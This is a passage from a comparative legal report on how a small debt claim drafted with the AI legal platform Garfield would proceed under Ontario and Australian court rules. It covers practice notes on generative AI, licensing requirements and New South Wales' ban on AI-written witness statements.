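Neither of those rules would have covered Taquidir's claim. The Federal Court does not hear ordinary debt disputes between private parties. In Ontario, her case would have gone to the Small Claims Court, which now takes claims of up to C$50,000, according to AvoidAClaim, a blog run by the province's insurer for lawyers. That court is part of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, but the Superior Court's AI rules are in its *Consolidated Civil Provincial Practice Direction* (2026), which excludes small claims. Unless the Small Claims Court has a separate rule, the main controls on AI there are the duties of the licensed lawyer or paralegal in charge.

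If a licensed firm used Garfield's software, the platform could draft the letter before claim much as it did in London. The next document, the plaintiff's claim, must describe what happened, where and when, and the claimant must attach any documents the claim is based on. Taquidir would have had to find her most important messages and invoices at the start, whereas the English procedure let her leave most of this until shortly before the hearing. Clients already tell the platform which terms they can prove with emails, so adapting it would mostly mean changing the order of its steps.

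The defendant would have filed the counterclaim on a separate form, and the platform could have drafted the claimant's defence to it. The court would have held a settlement conference instead of a telephone mediation. This is a private meeting where the parties try to settle the dispute. Software could help the claimant prepare for the meeting but not attend it for her.

If the case did not settle, the platform could also have produced the four witness statements. The Small Claims Court can accept written statements as evidence if the party serves them in time, and the other side can summon the witness for questioning.

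In Ontario, a lawyer or licensed paralegal could have argued the case at trial. The costs rule there would have been better for Taquidir than the English one, because a judge can normally order the loser to pay up to 15% of the amount claimed towards the winner's representation. On her claim, that is about C$1,965 (£1,050), which would have covered Li's fee. If she had lost, she could have been ordered to pay a similar sum.

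Taquidir's claim could therefore have proceeded in nearly the same way in Ontario. The software would have needed new forms and deadlines, and the business behind it would have needed different owners or admission to the sandbox.

### Practising certificates and court rules in Australia

Australasian Lawyer says that no equivalent of Garfield exists in Australia, where any regulated legal service must have a human lawyer with a practising certificate, a licence issued by state and territory bodies. But England has a similar requirement, which Garfield meets through Young.

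New South Wales may even be an easier place to start. A company there can practise law if at least one of its principals is a lawyer with the right kind of certificate, and non-lawyers can own shares in it, so Long and the investors could keep theirs. The company has to notify the regulator before it opens but, unlike Garfield, generally does not need its methods approved in advance. The regulator could still act against the firm later if the supervision turned out to be poor.

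Courts have done more than regulators to set limits on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, lists guidance on AI published by federal courts and by courts in five of Australia's six states as of 9 June 2026.

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued its practice note on 14 May, the day of Taquidir's hearing. It allows people to prepare court documents with AI, including witness statements, but calls for "particular caution" with evidence. A statement must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. Whoever files a document must check it against reliable sources, and asking a second AI tool to confirm the first is not enough. They must also be ready to identify which parts AI produced and explain how they verified them. Lawyers who rely on unchecked output may have to pay costs themselves or face their regulator.

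Garfield could probably satisfy these rules if it kept the witnesses' original answers and a record of what Young checked.

Victoria's County Court followed in June with similar rules. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) describes them as continuing the approach of the state's law reform commission. The court accepts that AI could widen access to justice but expects users to meet their existing legal and ethical duties, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers*.

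The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, which deals mainly with family and migration cases, issued its direction on 29 May, slightly earlier than Australasian Lawyer's article says. Its *Practice and procedure update* (2026) says that if someone misuses AI, the court can disregard material, order costs or refer them to a regulator.

Australasian Lawyer presented these rules alongside Garfield's win, but none of the three courts would normally hear a debt claim as small as Taquidir's. The most relevant rules for her would be those of the New South Wales Local Court, which has adopted a much stricter practice note.

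### Taquidir's claim in New South Wales

In New South Wales, Taquidir would have sued for her £7,000 (about A$13,200) in the Small Claims Division of the Local Court, which takes claims of up to A$20,000. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) has applied the state Supreme Court's rules on generative AI to all cases there since 12 January 2026.

The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) reproduces those rules. They treat the documents Garfield prepared for Taquidir in very different ways:

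| Document | Rule in New South Wales | Could an LLM draft it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before claim | None, because the rules cover court proceedings | Yes |
| Claim and answer to a counterclaim | No specific ban | Probably |
| Witness statements | AI must not generate or rephrase the evidence | No |
| Chronology and index for the trial bundle | Expressly allowed | Yes |
| Skeleton argument | Allowed if the author checks every reference | Yes |

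The four witness statements are the problem because each would have to state that nobody had used generative AI to produce its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting" the evidence. No witness could honestly have signed that if Garfield's LLM had written or polished the text. The rules let the court make exceptions for attachments to a statement but provide none for the statement itself.

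The platform could still have done some of the work. The ban does not cover tasks that are "merely preparatory", so an LLM could probably have sorted Taquidir's messages by date and suggested topics for each witness to cover. It also exempts software that only transcribes, translates or corrects spelling and grammar. Taquidir, whose first language is not English, could have spoken in her own language and had software turn the recording into English text, but a person would then have had to edit it into a statement. Even at two hours each, four statements would have taken a solicitor a full day, which a £400 bill would be hard pushed to cover.

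She could not have avoided the ban by using ChatGPT instead of Garfield, because the rules apply equally to people without lawyers. The English proposal, by contrast, would restrict only lawyers.

Confidentiality could cause a smaller problem. If Taquidir had obtained the defendant's bank records under a court order, Garfield could not have put them into its LLM without being satisfied that they would stay within a controlled system and not be used to train a model.

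The ban would matter more in this court than in London. The Small Claims Division usually decides cases from written statements and documents, without cross-examination unless the court allows it. Li might therefore never have heard the defendant say that Taquidir had agreed to work for free. She might not have needed a barrister, but the judge would have relied much more on the statements, which her lawyers would have had to write without an LLM.

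New South Wales may relax its rules on generative AI. In 2025, the state's Chief Justice, Andrew Bell, was unwilling to drop them, and some of his concerns about AI had grown (Neilson, 2025, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*). That November, he opened a review and invited lawyers to comment by 18 December (Bell, 2025, *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*). The rules were still under review in June 2026, according to the UNSW list. The Local Court adopted the rules along with any later amendments, so any change would automatically apply to small claims.
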